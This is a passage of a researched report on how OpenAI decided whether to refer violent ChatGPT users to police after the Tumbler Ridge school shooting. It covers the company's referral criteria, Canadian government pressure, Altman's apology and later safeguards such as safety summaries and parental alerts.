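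*Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported*, an essay on the case, argues that legislators drafted the emergency rule for clear-cut crises, and that it fits badly with the probabilities a chatbot company has to judge. The American exception has the same problem. Both suit the case of a user who says he is leaving for the school now, but fit poorly when a user has spent a week describing shootings without mentioning a date. People who want more reporting care most about this second kind of case. A company that reports many such users may be testing the limits of the law. OpenAI's lawyers may have had this in mind in the summer of 2025, although the account of the meeting mentions only privacy and over-enforcement.

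Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said in March 2026 that the country could protect people from imminent harm and still protect their privacy, with "appropriate thresholds", according to Global News' *AI regulation and Canadians' privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). He did not say what those thresholds should be. That week the government introduced a bill to give police more access to online data, but it would not have required AI companies to report anyone. Proposals to require reporting came later.

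### The therapist's duty to warn

American therapists have worked under a similar duty for about fifty years. Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told his therapist that he wanted to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who held Poddar briefly until a supervising psychologist had him released. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. Hers is the most famous case in favour of breaking confidentiality, but telling the police did not prevent her death.

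Her parents sued. In 1974 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must warn people whom their patients put in foreseeable danger, and in 1976 it broadened this to a duty to "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim". Warning the victim is one way to do that, and treating or committing the patient may be another. *No duty to warn in California* stresses that California now imposes only the duty to protect. State laws vary. By one count that Johnson and colleagues use, therapists have a mandatory duty in 33 states. In another 11 jurisdictions they may break confidentiality over a threat but don't have to, which is roughly OpenAI's position under the Stored Communications Act.

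A therapist who hears a violent fantasy can ask the patient whether he means it and whether he has a gun. OpenAI's reviewers can't, because they read the chat without speaking to the user. Johnson and colleagues recommend that therapists tell patients before reporting them. They cite research from 1982 in which therapists said that warnings they had discussed with the patient did not harm the relationship, or even helped it, while warnings given without the patient's knowledge damaged it.

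Critics predicted from the start that the duty would backfire, because dangerous patients would stop confiding in their therapists or therapists would refuse to treat them. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), which found that mandatory duties raised a state's homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or about 5%.

States adopted their laws in different years, which let him compare each state with itself before and after while using the others to account for national trends. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, an earlier version of the study, covers 1981 to 2003 and sets out the basic model, which in simplified form is:

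log(homicide rate) = α × (mandatory duty) + β × (discretionary duty) + controls + state effect + year effect + error

Each of the two duty terms equals 1 in years when a state has that kind of law and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for lasting differences in violence between states, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect the whole country. The controls include unemployment, police spending and a measure of crack cocaine use. After these adjustments, α measures the change in homicides associated with a mandatory duty, and its estimate was about 0.05, or 5%. The estimate of β, for states that leave the choice to the therapist, was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

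Edwards found a larger effect when he left out killings by strangers, as expected if the laws work through patients who name someone they know. The laws had almost no relationship with manslaughter, car theft or robbery, which suggests that the effect wasn't just part of a general rise in crime. He did not test why homicides rose. He cites a survey in which a quarter of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence, and a later one in which 60% said so, but he notes that therapists disliked the law and so had a reason to exaggerate.

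There seems to be no published rebuttal, but there are reasons to be wary of the result. The estimate has changed: *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010), a blog post, reproduces a January 2010 abstract that put the increase at roughly 9%. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Edwards cites British research in which people with recent contact with mental-health services committed about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, killings by that group would have had to rise by about half to push the total up by 5%. Edwards answers that the relevant group is bigger because it includes people whom the laws kept out of treatment altogether.

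A 2002 review that Johnson and colleagues cite found a mandatory duty in 27 states, while Edwards counted 33, largely because he included states whose courts had only signalled that they would impose one. Edwards's study depends on how the states are classified. Therapists also seem not to know the law well. In one survey, 76% of psychologists picked the wrong description of their own state's law, and many thought they had to warn people when they didn't. If therapists behave much the same whatever the law says, it is hard to see how a change in the law could have caused so many deaths. They also had little to fear from the courts. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) examined 70 cases from 1985 to 2006, and by Johnson and colleagues' account only six went in favour of the person suing.

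Opponents of reporting can therefore cite Edwards's finding as a warning, but it is a weak basis for predicting what would happen with ChatGPT. Even taken at face value, it is stronger evidence against a legal duty to report than against OpenAI's voluntary referrals, since states that left the decision to the therapist saw no clear rise in homicides. This somewhat helps the case for more voluntary referrals, but users can't tell the difference, and someone who is afraid of the police will keep quiet whether the company has to report him or merely might.

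## The looser referral criteria and the promises to Canada, August 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI says it loosened its referral criteria months before the Tumbler Ridge attack. It did not tell the public until 26 February 2026, sixteen days after the attack, when Canadian ministers were already demanding changes, so the looser criteria are easy to mistake for a response to the killings. The company has never published the criteria. Outsiders have to rely on three short descriptions and a set of promises to the Canadian government.

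### Three descriptions of the rule

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August, two months after the ban. The post is mainly about users in mental distress, and only two of its sentences mention the police. O'Leary described the criteria again in her February 2026 letter to Evan Solomon, the artificial intelligence minister, as did OpenAI in its 28 April post on community safety.

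| | August 2025 post | February 2026 letter | April 2026 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a referral | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "imminent and credible risk" | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| If a case meets the test | OpenAI "may refer it" | The case merits a referral | "we notify law enforcement" |
| Target, means and timing | Not mentioned | The user need not discuss them | The user need not "explicitly discuss" them |
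| Who decides | A small team trained on the usage policies | Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases | The same experts help |
| Users at risk of self-harm | Not referred, for privacy reasons | Police not mentioned | ChatGPT points them to help; police not mentioned |

The most important change concerns whether a user has discussed the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user might be about to turn violent without discussing any of these. This implies that reviewers used to look for such details before calling the police, though OpenAI has not said whether it required all three.

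The April wording also replaced August's "may refer" with "notify", so the company can no longer choose to withhold a case from police once reviewers have found an imminent and credible risk. Reviewers still have considerable discretion in deciding whether a risk is imminent and credible.

Some of the other differences probably mean less than they seem to. The word "credible" is missing from the August post, but OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that credibility was already part of the test in June 2025. By April, "serious physical harm" had become "harm", which read literally would include minor harm such as a shove. But in the same post OpenAI reserves its deeper investigations for signs of "potentially serious, real-world harm", so it is unlikely to be reporting such minor cases. OpenAI also no longer says that it excludes suicidal users from police referrals, but the April test still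 covers only harm to others, and there is no sign that it has started sending police to suicidal users.

All three descriptions mention imminence. OpenAI loosened its criteria for what a user has to write, but it must still believe that violence is imminent before it contacts police.

### When OpenAI made the change

O'Leary wrote only that OpenAI made the change "several months ago". She was writing just over two weeks after the attack, so the change came before it. If the August post described the criteria then in force, OpenAI loosened them between 26 August 2025 and 10 February 2026. Global News asked the company for the exact date but had received no answer when it published its report on the letter.

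OpenAI lowered its threshold for referring users to police, and if O'Leary's dates are right, it did so before the pressure on the company began. Politicians have sometimes put the events in a different order. In a Senate of Canada debate, Senator Hay said that OpenAI had agreed to "raise referral thresholds", when it had lowered them, and that it did so only after sustained pressure. The pressure may still explain why the public heard about the change.

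No published source links the change to the summer 2025 meeting at which OpenAI staff discussed about ten cases. The timing would fit, and the meeting was held to set referral criteria. But O'Leary did not mention it, and attributed the change to the company's work with outside experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. OpenAI also published the stricter wording in late August, so if the meeting did settle on looser criteria, the company had not yet updated its public description.

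The early date counts in OpenAI's favor, because it suggests that the company saw a weakness in its criteria before the shooting. But if OpenAI loosened the criteria in, say, October 2025, it had about four months before the attack to review the users it had recently banned for violence. OpenAI has said that Van Rootselaar's banned account would have met the new criteria. There is no sign that anyone looked at the account again in that time.

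### How the criteria apply to an invented user

Suppose a user describes shootings to ChatGPT four days in a row. The scenes get longer each evening, but he never names a target, weapon or date, and he never says he intends to do anything.

Under the August 2025 description, software would probably flag him and reviewers might well ban him. OpenAI would be unlikely to refer him to police, because nothing he wrote shows that an attack is near. This is roughly what happened to Van Rootselaar in June 2025, as far as outsiders can tell.

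Under the newer criteria, the missing details no longer rule out a referral. Reviewers can consider the four days together and ask a behavioural expert what the pattern suggests. If the user has also written that he was expelled last month, has stopped sleeping and wants people to remember his name, they may decide to call the police. They will probably decide that he is writing a novel if he keeps asking ChatGPT to fix the dialogue and shorten the second chapter.

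The case is difficult when there is neither kind of clue. Reviewers would still have to call the risk imminent before referring him, and they could tell very little from four evenings of violent scenes about whether an attack is a week or a year away.

### Why OpenAI says it would now report the banned account

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today". She explained this only briefly, but the likely reason is the change in criteria. In June the company looked for "credible and imminent planning" and found none. It now assesses risk instead, and several days of scenarios involving gun violence might well meet that test.

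The word "imminent" makes the claim harder to accept. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the ban, so if "imminent" means within days or weeks, the violence was not imminent at the time of the June 2025 chats. OpenAI may now use the word more loosely than its dictionary meaning. Or the chats may have looked more urgent than the public descriptions suggest, which would make the June decision harder to defend.

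Hindsight is another problem, because everyone at OpenAI who reassessed the account in February 2026 knew that its owner had just killed eight people. A fair test would mix her chats with those of other users banned for violent writing and give them to reviewers who did not know which user had become a killer. It would also count how many of the other users the reviewers wanted to report. OpenAI has not described running such a test.

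Outsiders can't run this test because they have neither the full criteria nor the chats, but the police are better placed to do so. According to CFJC Today, RCMP constable Jonathan Paquin wrote in a court filing that OpenAI had voluntarily told police about two accounts. On 6 March a judge ordered the company to produce the records from both. Premier Eby said police had transcripts in February, so OpenAI may have handed over some of the material earlier. But the RCMP were investigating a shooting, and Paquin wrote that as far as he knew OpenAI was not under investigation for the offence named in the filing.

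The chat logs that a California judge has ordered released on 8 December should help. OpenAI had argued that the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act justified keeping them secret. Judge Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for a seal and that the province opposed one, The Canadian Press reported. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, the Act's emergency exception will no longer determine whom OpenAI may report.

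Corley wrote that the user had "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". A reviewer working with a behavioural expert might give that a lot of weight, but only if the user had written it by June 2025, and the news agency's account does not make clear when she wrote it. The conversations about weapons and explosives may matter most to a decision about calling the police, but they will stay out of the release for now.

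Other inquiries could eventually find out more. On 3 March, British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, announced an inquest that will consider the role of artificial intelligence. The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating, but OpenAI is challenging the order to produce documents.

### The ministers' meeting of 24 February

Solomon had summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa after the Journal revealed the ban. The ministers of justice, public safety and culture joined him at the meeting on 24 February. They did not discuss the details of the shooting, which police were still investigating, according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*. Solomon wanted companies to report "credible warning signs" quickly when public safety was at stake, instead of just reviewing them internally.

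Solomon said he was disappointed that OpenAI had presented "no substantial new safety measures", Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reported. The ministers gave the company a few days to propose some and threatened to legislate if it did not, according to Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures or be forced to* (2026).

Justice minister Sean Fraser told reporters that there were issues with how OpenAI assessed the credibility and imminence of a threat, the same two terms its staff had been struggling with. He said that handling these properly could prevent future tragedies, according to Global News' *Minister ‘disappointed’ in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* (2026). He did not say how soon an attack would have to be expected for a threat to count as imminent.

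That evening an OpenAI spokesperson told Global News that the company had changed its referral protocol "over the past several months", but gave no details. This is odd, because two days later OpenAI told the same ministers that it would have referred Van Rootselaar's account to the police under the new protocol, which they would surely have wanted to know. Perhaps OpenAI did tell them on the 24th and they did not consider it new, or it may not yet have checked the account against the newer criteria.

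### The four commitments in O'Leary's letter

In the letter of 26 February, OpenAI promised to keep strengthening its referral criteria, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, tailor ChatGPT's help for distressed users to where they live, and get better at catching banned users who return. O'Leary called these commitments "immediate" but set no deadlines.

OpenAI said it would work with the Canadian government and experts on the referral criteria and be transparent about its reports to police. Two months later it described the criteria in almost the same words as in the letter, so outsiders cannot tell whether Canada had influenced them by then. It has done more about transparency, later giving a quarterly figure for its referrals, which it had not done before the attack.

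After the shooting, OpenAI asked the provincial government how to reach the RCMP, which showed that it needed a police contact. Solomon said in March that Altman had agreed to set one up, and Pierre Moreau, the government's representative in the Senate, later listed this among the government's demands. Neither OpenAI nor the RCMP seems to have confirmed publicly that the contact exists.

The promise about local help continued work that OpenAI had started before the shooting. In August 2025 it was adapting its crisis resources for the United States and Europe and planned to add other markets. OpenAI said in an April 2026 post that ChatGPT was offering "localized crisis resources" to people in distress. That suggests OpenAI has at least partly kept this promise, though the post does not mention Canada.

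Progress on stopping banned users who return is the hardest to judge. OpenAI wrote in April that it takes steps to detect and stop their new accounts, but it already had a system for this when it missed Van Rootselaar's second account. It has not published how many returning users it catches, and it cannot know the number it misses.

Under the same heading, O'Leary also made a less noticed promise to periodically reassess the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence. This could matter as much as the looser referral criteria, because reviewers see a user's chats and apply those criteria only if the software flags the user.

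Eby called the letter "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge". He objected that OpenAI was still setting its own threshold and faced no apparent consequences for failing to meet it. Taylor Owen, who directs the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University and advises the government on online safety, said the government was wrong to use the threat of regulation to get companies to regulate themselves (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*).

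The criticism is fair as applied to the letter, because it would be hard to say on what date, or by what measure, OpenAI had broken any of the four promises.

### Solomon's call with Altman on 4 March

Solomon spoke to Altman by video the following week, on 4 March, and afterwards published a list of things he said Altman had agreed to do. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* noted that the commitments closely mirrored those in O'Leary's letter. Both the letter and the list included the police contact and the local support services.

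A few of the promises were new. OpenAI said it would consider how to bring Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and law enforcement into the review of high-risk cases involving Canadian users, but did not commit to including them. It also promised the government a full report on the systems it was developing to identify high-risk offenders and people who repeatedly break its rules. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published that report.

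Solomon also told Altman that the people of Tumbler Ridge deserved an apology, according to The Canadian Press' *Solomon tells OpenAI CEO Sam Altman that Tumbler Ridge deserves apology* (2026). Altman apologized the next month.

### The review of old cases

Solomon's most demanding request was that OpenAI review cases it had already closed. He wanted the company to apply its newer criteria to users it had flagged earlier, and to promptly report to the RCMP any it would have referred under those criteria. Ernst's report for the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines, *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, quotes the minister as saying that Altman "confirmed they are undertaking" the review.

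An OpenAI spokesperson told BetaKit that Altman and Solomon had discussed stronger referral criteria and more attention to "country and community context", but did not specifically address the review. The company also declined to comment when The Logic, a Canadian business publication, asked about the request, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. The only evidence that a review took place is therefore Solomon's account of what Altman told him. Solomon had no obvious reason to invent it, and OpenAI does not seem to have contradicted him, but he did have a reason to present the call as a success.

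The scope of the review is also unclear. Solomon's statement refers to "previously flagged cases", while Osman reported that Solomon wanted OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year. Doing so might take a large staff many months, because software flags far more messages than people ever investigate. Reopening only the cases that had reached the investigations team would be much quicker, but would miss anyone whom a first reviewer had wrongly dismissed.

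The year before March 2026 would include June 2025, when OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar. It would probably also cover most or all of the roughly ten cases from the summer 2025 meeting, including any that OpenAI had decided not to report.

A test of imminence also works badly for old cases. A chat from July 2025 can hardly show that someone is about to attack in March 2026, and if OpenAI banned the user at the time, it may have seen nothing from that person since. Solomon's statement avoids this problem because its test is whether OpenAI would have referred the case under the newer criteria. That leaves the police to find out what has happened since. They can do that, and a user who has bought a gun since the ban is well worth finding. But others would get a call from an officer about something they typed eight months earlier and may barely remember.

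OpenAI has not published how many cases it reopened, how many it sent to the RCMP, or what officers found. It is also unclear whether it reopened cases outside Canada, where most of its users live. Solomon's statement mentions reports only to the RCMP, although the reasons for reviewing Canadian users' chats again apply equally to users in other countries.

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute's examination

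On 4 March, Solomon also said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine "OpenAI's model" and advise his office. The federal government had created the institute in November 2024 to work on the risks of AI. Testing the model, the software that answers users, would show how ChatGPT responds to someone who repeatedly brings up violence, but not when employees call the police. Osman, however, described the task as an assessment of OpenAI's new safety protocols, which would include the referral criteria.

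Solomon told a Liberal Party convention in Montreal that by 10 April the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. He promised, "We will get accountability" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). This was an advance on the February meeting. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Owen's research centre, has argued that ministers should never have needed to summon the company. It says that if Canada had set up an online safety regulator with power over chatbots, the government would already have known the companies' thresholds for escalating a case.

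The institute does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, almost eight months after Solomon's announcement. Its report may be finished but unpublished, since Solomon asked the institute to advise him and did not promise to release the advice. He also spoke only of protocols, which would let the institute check whether the written criteria changed and when, a date OpenAI has not given. To find out whether reviewers would have reported Van Rootselaar, the institute would also need her chats and many chats from people who never hurt anyone.

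## Altman's apology and the safeguards announced in April and May 2026

On 5 March, the day after his call with Solomon, Altman joined a call with British Columbia's premier, David Eby, Tumbler Ridge's mayor, Darryl Krakowka, and O'Leary, who had signed the February letter. Eby said afterwards that "Mr. Altman is prepared to apologize". He added that everyone on the call thought an apology was necessary but nowhere near sufficient, CTV News reported. That evening, OpenAI confirmed that Altman would apologize and that the company would help draw up recommendations for a legal duty to report dangerous users.

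Eby gave OpenAI some credit because Altman had not been obliged to take the call and a review by the premier's staff suggested that OpenAI had better reporting standards than similar companies operating in Canada. He still considered those standards too weak because they let the company choose whether to report a user.

### The letter of 23 April

Altman dated his letter 23 April, seven weeks after the call. It became public the next day, when Eby shared it on social media and the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines printed it in full in *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge*. Altman wrote that he had waited because he, Eby and Krakowka had agreed the community needed time to grieve.

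The letter is under 300 words long and consists mostly of condolences. Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not told the police about the account it shut down in June. He did not explain why the company had decided not to, or say that the decision broke its rules at the time. The apology is therefore compatible with OpenAI's position that the account did not meet its criteria for referral to police.

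The Next Web (2026) argued that "[t]he detection worked" and that Altman was apologizing for what happened afterward. That is true of Van Rootselaar's first account, but OpenAI did not detect the second until after the killings, and Altman did not mention it in the letter. He also did not mention anything ChatGPT may have written to Van Rootselaar, which is a large part of what the families are suing over.

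Altman's promises in the letter were vaguer than the ones OpenAI had confirmed in March. He reaffirmed a commitment to find ways to prevent similar tragedies and wrote that the company would keep working "with all levels of government". He did not mention a duty to report, or name a safeguard or a date. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the letter was authentic and declined to comment further. When CNN (2026) asked for comment, OpenAI pointed to its February letter to Solomon, so its public answer on what would change was still the list of commitments in that letter.

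### How officials and residents received it

Eby called the apology necessary "yet grossly insufficient for the devastation done to the families", much as he had in March. Krakowka did not respond to its contents. The District of Tumbler Ridge acknowledged in a press release that the letter might stir up a range of emotions, and said it would not comment further on it. Tumbler RidgeLines reported that two local politicians, provincial legislator Larry Neufeld and federal MP Bob Zimmer, were still asking for a full public hearing into the shooting.

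Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter, Maya Gebala, survived a gunshot wound to the head with severe brain injuries, rejected the apology. "We do not accept it," she said. She called the letter "empty, soulless" and asked whether Altman had used ChatGPT to write it. She said OpenAI had played "a game of chance with our community" that only the town could lose, according to Energeticcity.ca's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C., families sue Altman and OpenAI over shooting* (2026). Edmonds spoke for the town as well as herself, but she was also suing OpenAI, and few other residents' views of the letter are on record.

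The province was still dissatisfied in September, when its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that the commitments made by Altman and O'Leary "have yet to be matched by meaningful action" for the people most affected (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Sharma was talking mainly about help for survivors and the town, which is rebuilding its school, so changes to ChatGPT would not have answered her complaint.

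### The post of 28 April

Four days after the letter came out, OpenAI described its safeguards in the post on community safety that also set out its referral criteria. The post began with mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against public officials, which OpenAI called "an unacceptable and grave reality", but it did not mention Tumbler Ridge.

Maggie Harrison Dupré, a reporter for the technology site Futurism, found the omission bizarre. In *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, Harrison Dupré wrote that a reader who didn't know the background would think OpenAI was preparing for dangers that were still theoretical. The article lists several cases of real violence by people who had used ChatGPT. In one, the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 had reportedly asked the chatbot about his gun's safety catch just before he opened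 fire, and received detailed instructions.

OpenAI published the post while reporters were asking it about seven new lawsuits from Tumbler Ridge families. The lawsuits became public the next day, and Harrison Dupré thought they had almost certainly prompted the post.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered this criticism directly. The closest it came was a statement on the April lawsuits, in which it said it had a "zero tolerance" policy on the use of its tools to assist violence and had strengthened its safeguards, Bond reported. The seven lawsuits might explain why OpenAI did not name the case in a post about its products, though it was hardly hiding the connection, since Altman had named the town in public only days earlier. Because the post left out the case, OpenAI never explained which of the listed measures would have made a difference with Van Rootselaar. The zero-tolerance policy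 would not have made a difference, because OpenAI did ban her in June 2025.

The families' lawyers wrote that OpenAI promises improvements after every tragedy but has never promised to stop ChatGPT from discussing violence and self-harm with users altogether, Energeticcity.ca reported. OpenAI's post confirms that it did not intend to do so. The company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could help someone commit violence, but wants it to answer neutral questions about violence for factual, historical or educational reasons, without operational detail.

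If ChatGPT refused to discuss violence at all, it would shut out history students, crime writers and people trying to understand an attack on their own town. Dangerous users might also learn to keep quiet, and OpenAI's software can only flag what they type. The lawyers would answer that a chatbot that keeps discussing violence with a disturbed teenager may be making them worse. In October 2026, OpenAI moved slightly toward the lawyers' position by restricting what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons.

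### Which measures were new

OpenAI presented old and new measures together in its 28 April post. The table sorts them by the date they took effect, or by the date OpenAI announced them if it gave no starting date. It also includes two later measures.

| Measure | Group | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from mental-health and behavioural experts | In place before the apology | OpenAI described it in October 2025 and February 2026 |
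| Blocking of repeat accounts | In place before the apology | The system existed when it missed Van Rootselaar's second account |
| Alerts to parents about a teenager's acute distress | In place before the apology | Running by February 2026 |
| Better recognition of warning signs in long conversations | Announced within days | 28 April |
| Structured criteria for assessing serious cases | Announced within days | 28 April |
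| Trusted contact | Delivered later | Launch began on 7 May |
| Safety summaries, which link separate conversations | Delivered later | OpenAI described them on 14 May |
| Alerts to parents about bans for violent activity | Delivered later | 13 July |

The two measures in the middle group may not have been new. OpenAI wrote that it had already strengthened ChatGPT's handling of long conversations, and described the structured criteria as part of its normal procedure. It had been working on long conversations since at least August 2025, when it admitted in a post that its safeguards were less reliable in them because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might at first give a suicidal user a hotline number, but many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules. In the same post, the company said it was looking for ways to carry a warning from one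 chat to the next and was considering trusted contacts.

The apology doesn't seem to have produced most of these measures, though public pressure may have sped some of them up. On 27 February, OpenAI promised a trusted contact feature "soon" in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and it repeated the promise in almost identical words on 28 April.

The experts do at least two jobs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental-health specialists helped train ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress, and that 65–80% fewer responses fell short of what the company wanted. Experts also help staff assess difficult cases of possible violence, which matters more for referrals. OpenAI has not said how many experts do this or whether staff must follow their advice.

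OpenAI and the families disagree about the blocking of repeat accounts. Global News' *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting police* (2026) repeated OpenAI's explanation that its system had missed Van Rootselaar. According to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026), the families say there was nothing to evade, because she followed OpenAI's own instructions for opening a new account after a ban and used another email address. Both accounts could be partly true if the system looked for certain signs and a new email address was enough to avoid them. OpenAI did not explain in the April post how it recognizes the same person behind a different address, possibly to keep that information from people who want to get around a ban.

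### How safety summaries work

ChatGPT can miss a danger when the warning signs are spread over several chats. For example, a user might tell it on Monday that his old classmates deserve to suffer, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask what time a certain school holds its assemblies. Any parent might ask the same thing, so if ChatGPT sees only Thursday's chat, it will probably help.

The company's remedy is a safety summary, a short factual note about something worrying in an earlier conversation. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published on 14 May, a model trained for reasoning about safety writes the note. ChatGPT can take the note into account if it is relevant to a serious safety concern in a later conversation. It might then refuse some details, try to calm the user down or suggest something safer. In the example,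 a note about Monday's chat could lead ChatGPT to withhold the assembly times and ask the user how he is doing.

The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it does not use them to personalize ChatGPT or as a general memory. It also says psychiatrists and psychologists advised it on when to create a summary and how much earlier context to include.

OpenAI keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" but has not said how long. The period matters for planned violence because a summary that expires after a few weeks would help with a sudden crisis but would miss most of a long build-up. About eight months passed between Van Rootselaar's ban and her attack. OpenAI may keep temporary chats, which do not appear in a user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes, but it has not said that the same limit applies to the summaries.

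Users can't avoid this system by switching off ChatGPT's memory. According to OpenAI's help page *Data controls in ChatGPT*, safety features may still use "limited, safety-relevant context" in rare, high-risk situations. The same applies to temporary chats, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. If users could opt out, the people the system is for would be among the first to do so. But someone who opened a temporary chat to confide something painful might reasonably have expected ChatGPT not to use earlier conversations.

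The summaries affect how ChatGPT responds. OpenAI did not say in the post whether its reviewers can read them or whether a summary can trigger a flag, so there is no evidence that they lead to more referrals. Each summary is presumably tied to a single account, in which case none from Van Rootselaar's first account would have carried over to her second.

### OpenAI's tests of the summaries

OpenAI tested the updates on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, in which the danger became clear only gradually. It compared how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response with and without the updates. Some tests used one long conversation, while others spread the warning signs over several. OpenAI gave results for the multi-conversation tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

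The company reported the improvements but not the rates before and after. If the figures are relative increases, as "improved by 52%" usually means, each earlier rate has a maximum, because no model can respond safely more than 100% of the time. A rate that rose by 52% cannot have started above 100 ÷ 1.52, or about 66%. The last column of the table gives this maximum for each test.

| Test | Type of harm | Increase in safe responses | Highest possible rate before |
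|---|---|---|---|
| Several conversations | Harm to others | 52% | 66% |
| Several conversations | Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| One long conversation | Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation | Harm to others | 16% | 86% |

Before the update, then, ChatGPT gave the wrong kind of response in at least a third of the test cases where a user revealed a danger to others over several chats. If OpenAI meant percentage points instead, ChatGPT gave the right kind of response in at most 48% of them. The cases were deliberately hard, so ChatGPT would have failed much less often in ordinary use.

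The size of an increase is a poor guide to how safe ChatGPT became, because the result depends on the starting rate. A 52% rise could take the rate of safe responses from 20% to about 30%, which would still be very poor, or from 65% to 99%. The 16% rise is the smallest, but if it took the rate from 80% to 93%, it removed almost two-thirds of the failures.

OpenAI also checked the quality of the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and a less reassuring 4.34 for factuality. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that about two-thirds of the scores were 4 and the rest 5, with small errors common and serious ones absent. It could also mean that about five-sixths of the scores were 5 and the rest 1. The difference matters because a summary that wrongly records a threat could make ChatGPT treat a harmless person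 with suspicion in later chats. OpenAI did not publish the spread of scores or say whether people or software gave them.

Both averages cover only summaries that the system wrote, so they don't measure how often it failed to write one for a dangerous user. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without summaries in everyday chats. That is good evidence that the feature doesn't make ChatGPT worse for most people, but mistakes would harm a small group, such as novelists who write about murder, and that harm could easily fail to show up in an average.

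The tests' main limitation is that they measured ChatGPT's replies to invented conversations, not what real users did next, such as calming down after a careful refusal or going to another chatbot. They also did not cover the decision Altman apologized for. In June 2025, software flagged the account and people read the chats, and a better reply from ChatGPT would not have helped them decide whether to call the police.

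### Alerts to friends and parents

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had few options between quietly banning a user and calling the police. Two of the later measures involve telling someone who knows the user.

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out on 7 May, lets an adult choose another adult for the company to alert in a crisis. Under the process described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the person chosen has a week to accept the invitation. If automated systems later detect that the user may be seriously considering self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they agree that it is serious, the contact gets a brief message, without chat transcripts, saying that self-harm came up and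 suggesting that they check in with the user.

The feature does not cover threats to other people. It could still reach some potential attackers, since many are also suicidal, and Van Rootselaar killed herself at the school. But it works only for adults who sign up in advance, and someone planning a shooting has good reason not to enroll.

The alerts to parents are closer to the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let a parent link an account to a teenager's. Parents can't read the chats, but OpenAI may tell them if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* reported that OpenAI was extending these alerts to teenagers who might be a danger to others. Under the new rule, which OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* dates to 13 July 2026, the company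 also alerts parents when it bans a linked teenager for violent activity. It does not intend the alerts to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger.

If this rule had been in place in June 2025, OpenAI could have told a parent about the ban even if it thought the case was too weak to report to the police. A parent knows whether there are guns in the house and can talk to the child that evening. But the rule would have helped only if OpenAI's records had listed Van Rootselaar as a teenager and her mother had linked her own account to hers, and nothing suggests that either was true. Parents may also fail to act on a warning, or be in danger themselves, as Van Rootselaar's mother was when she became one of the first two people her child killed.

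## Lawsuits and proposed laws on who decides, April to December 2026

The safeguards OpenAI announced in the spring left the company to decide whether to call the police. Victims of the shooting and the government of British Columbia have sued over the decision OpenAI made in June 2025. Several people, including a former OpenAI investigator, want laws that would limit the company's discretion.

The debate among OpenAI's staff is central to the lawsuits. OpenAI noticed Van Rootselaar's first account, and some of its staff reportedly wanted to report her, so the plaintiffs can argue that the company knew about the danger and chose to keep quiet. This makes it harder for OpenAI to plead that a company with hundreds of millions of users will always miss some dangerous ones.

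### The lawsuits

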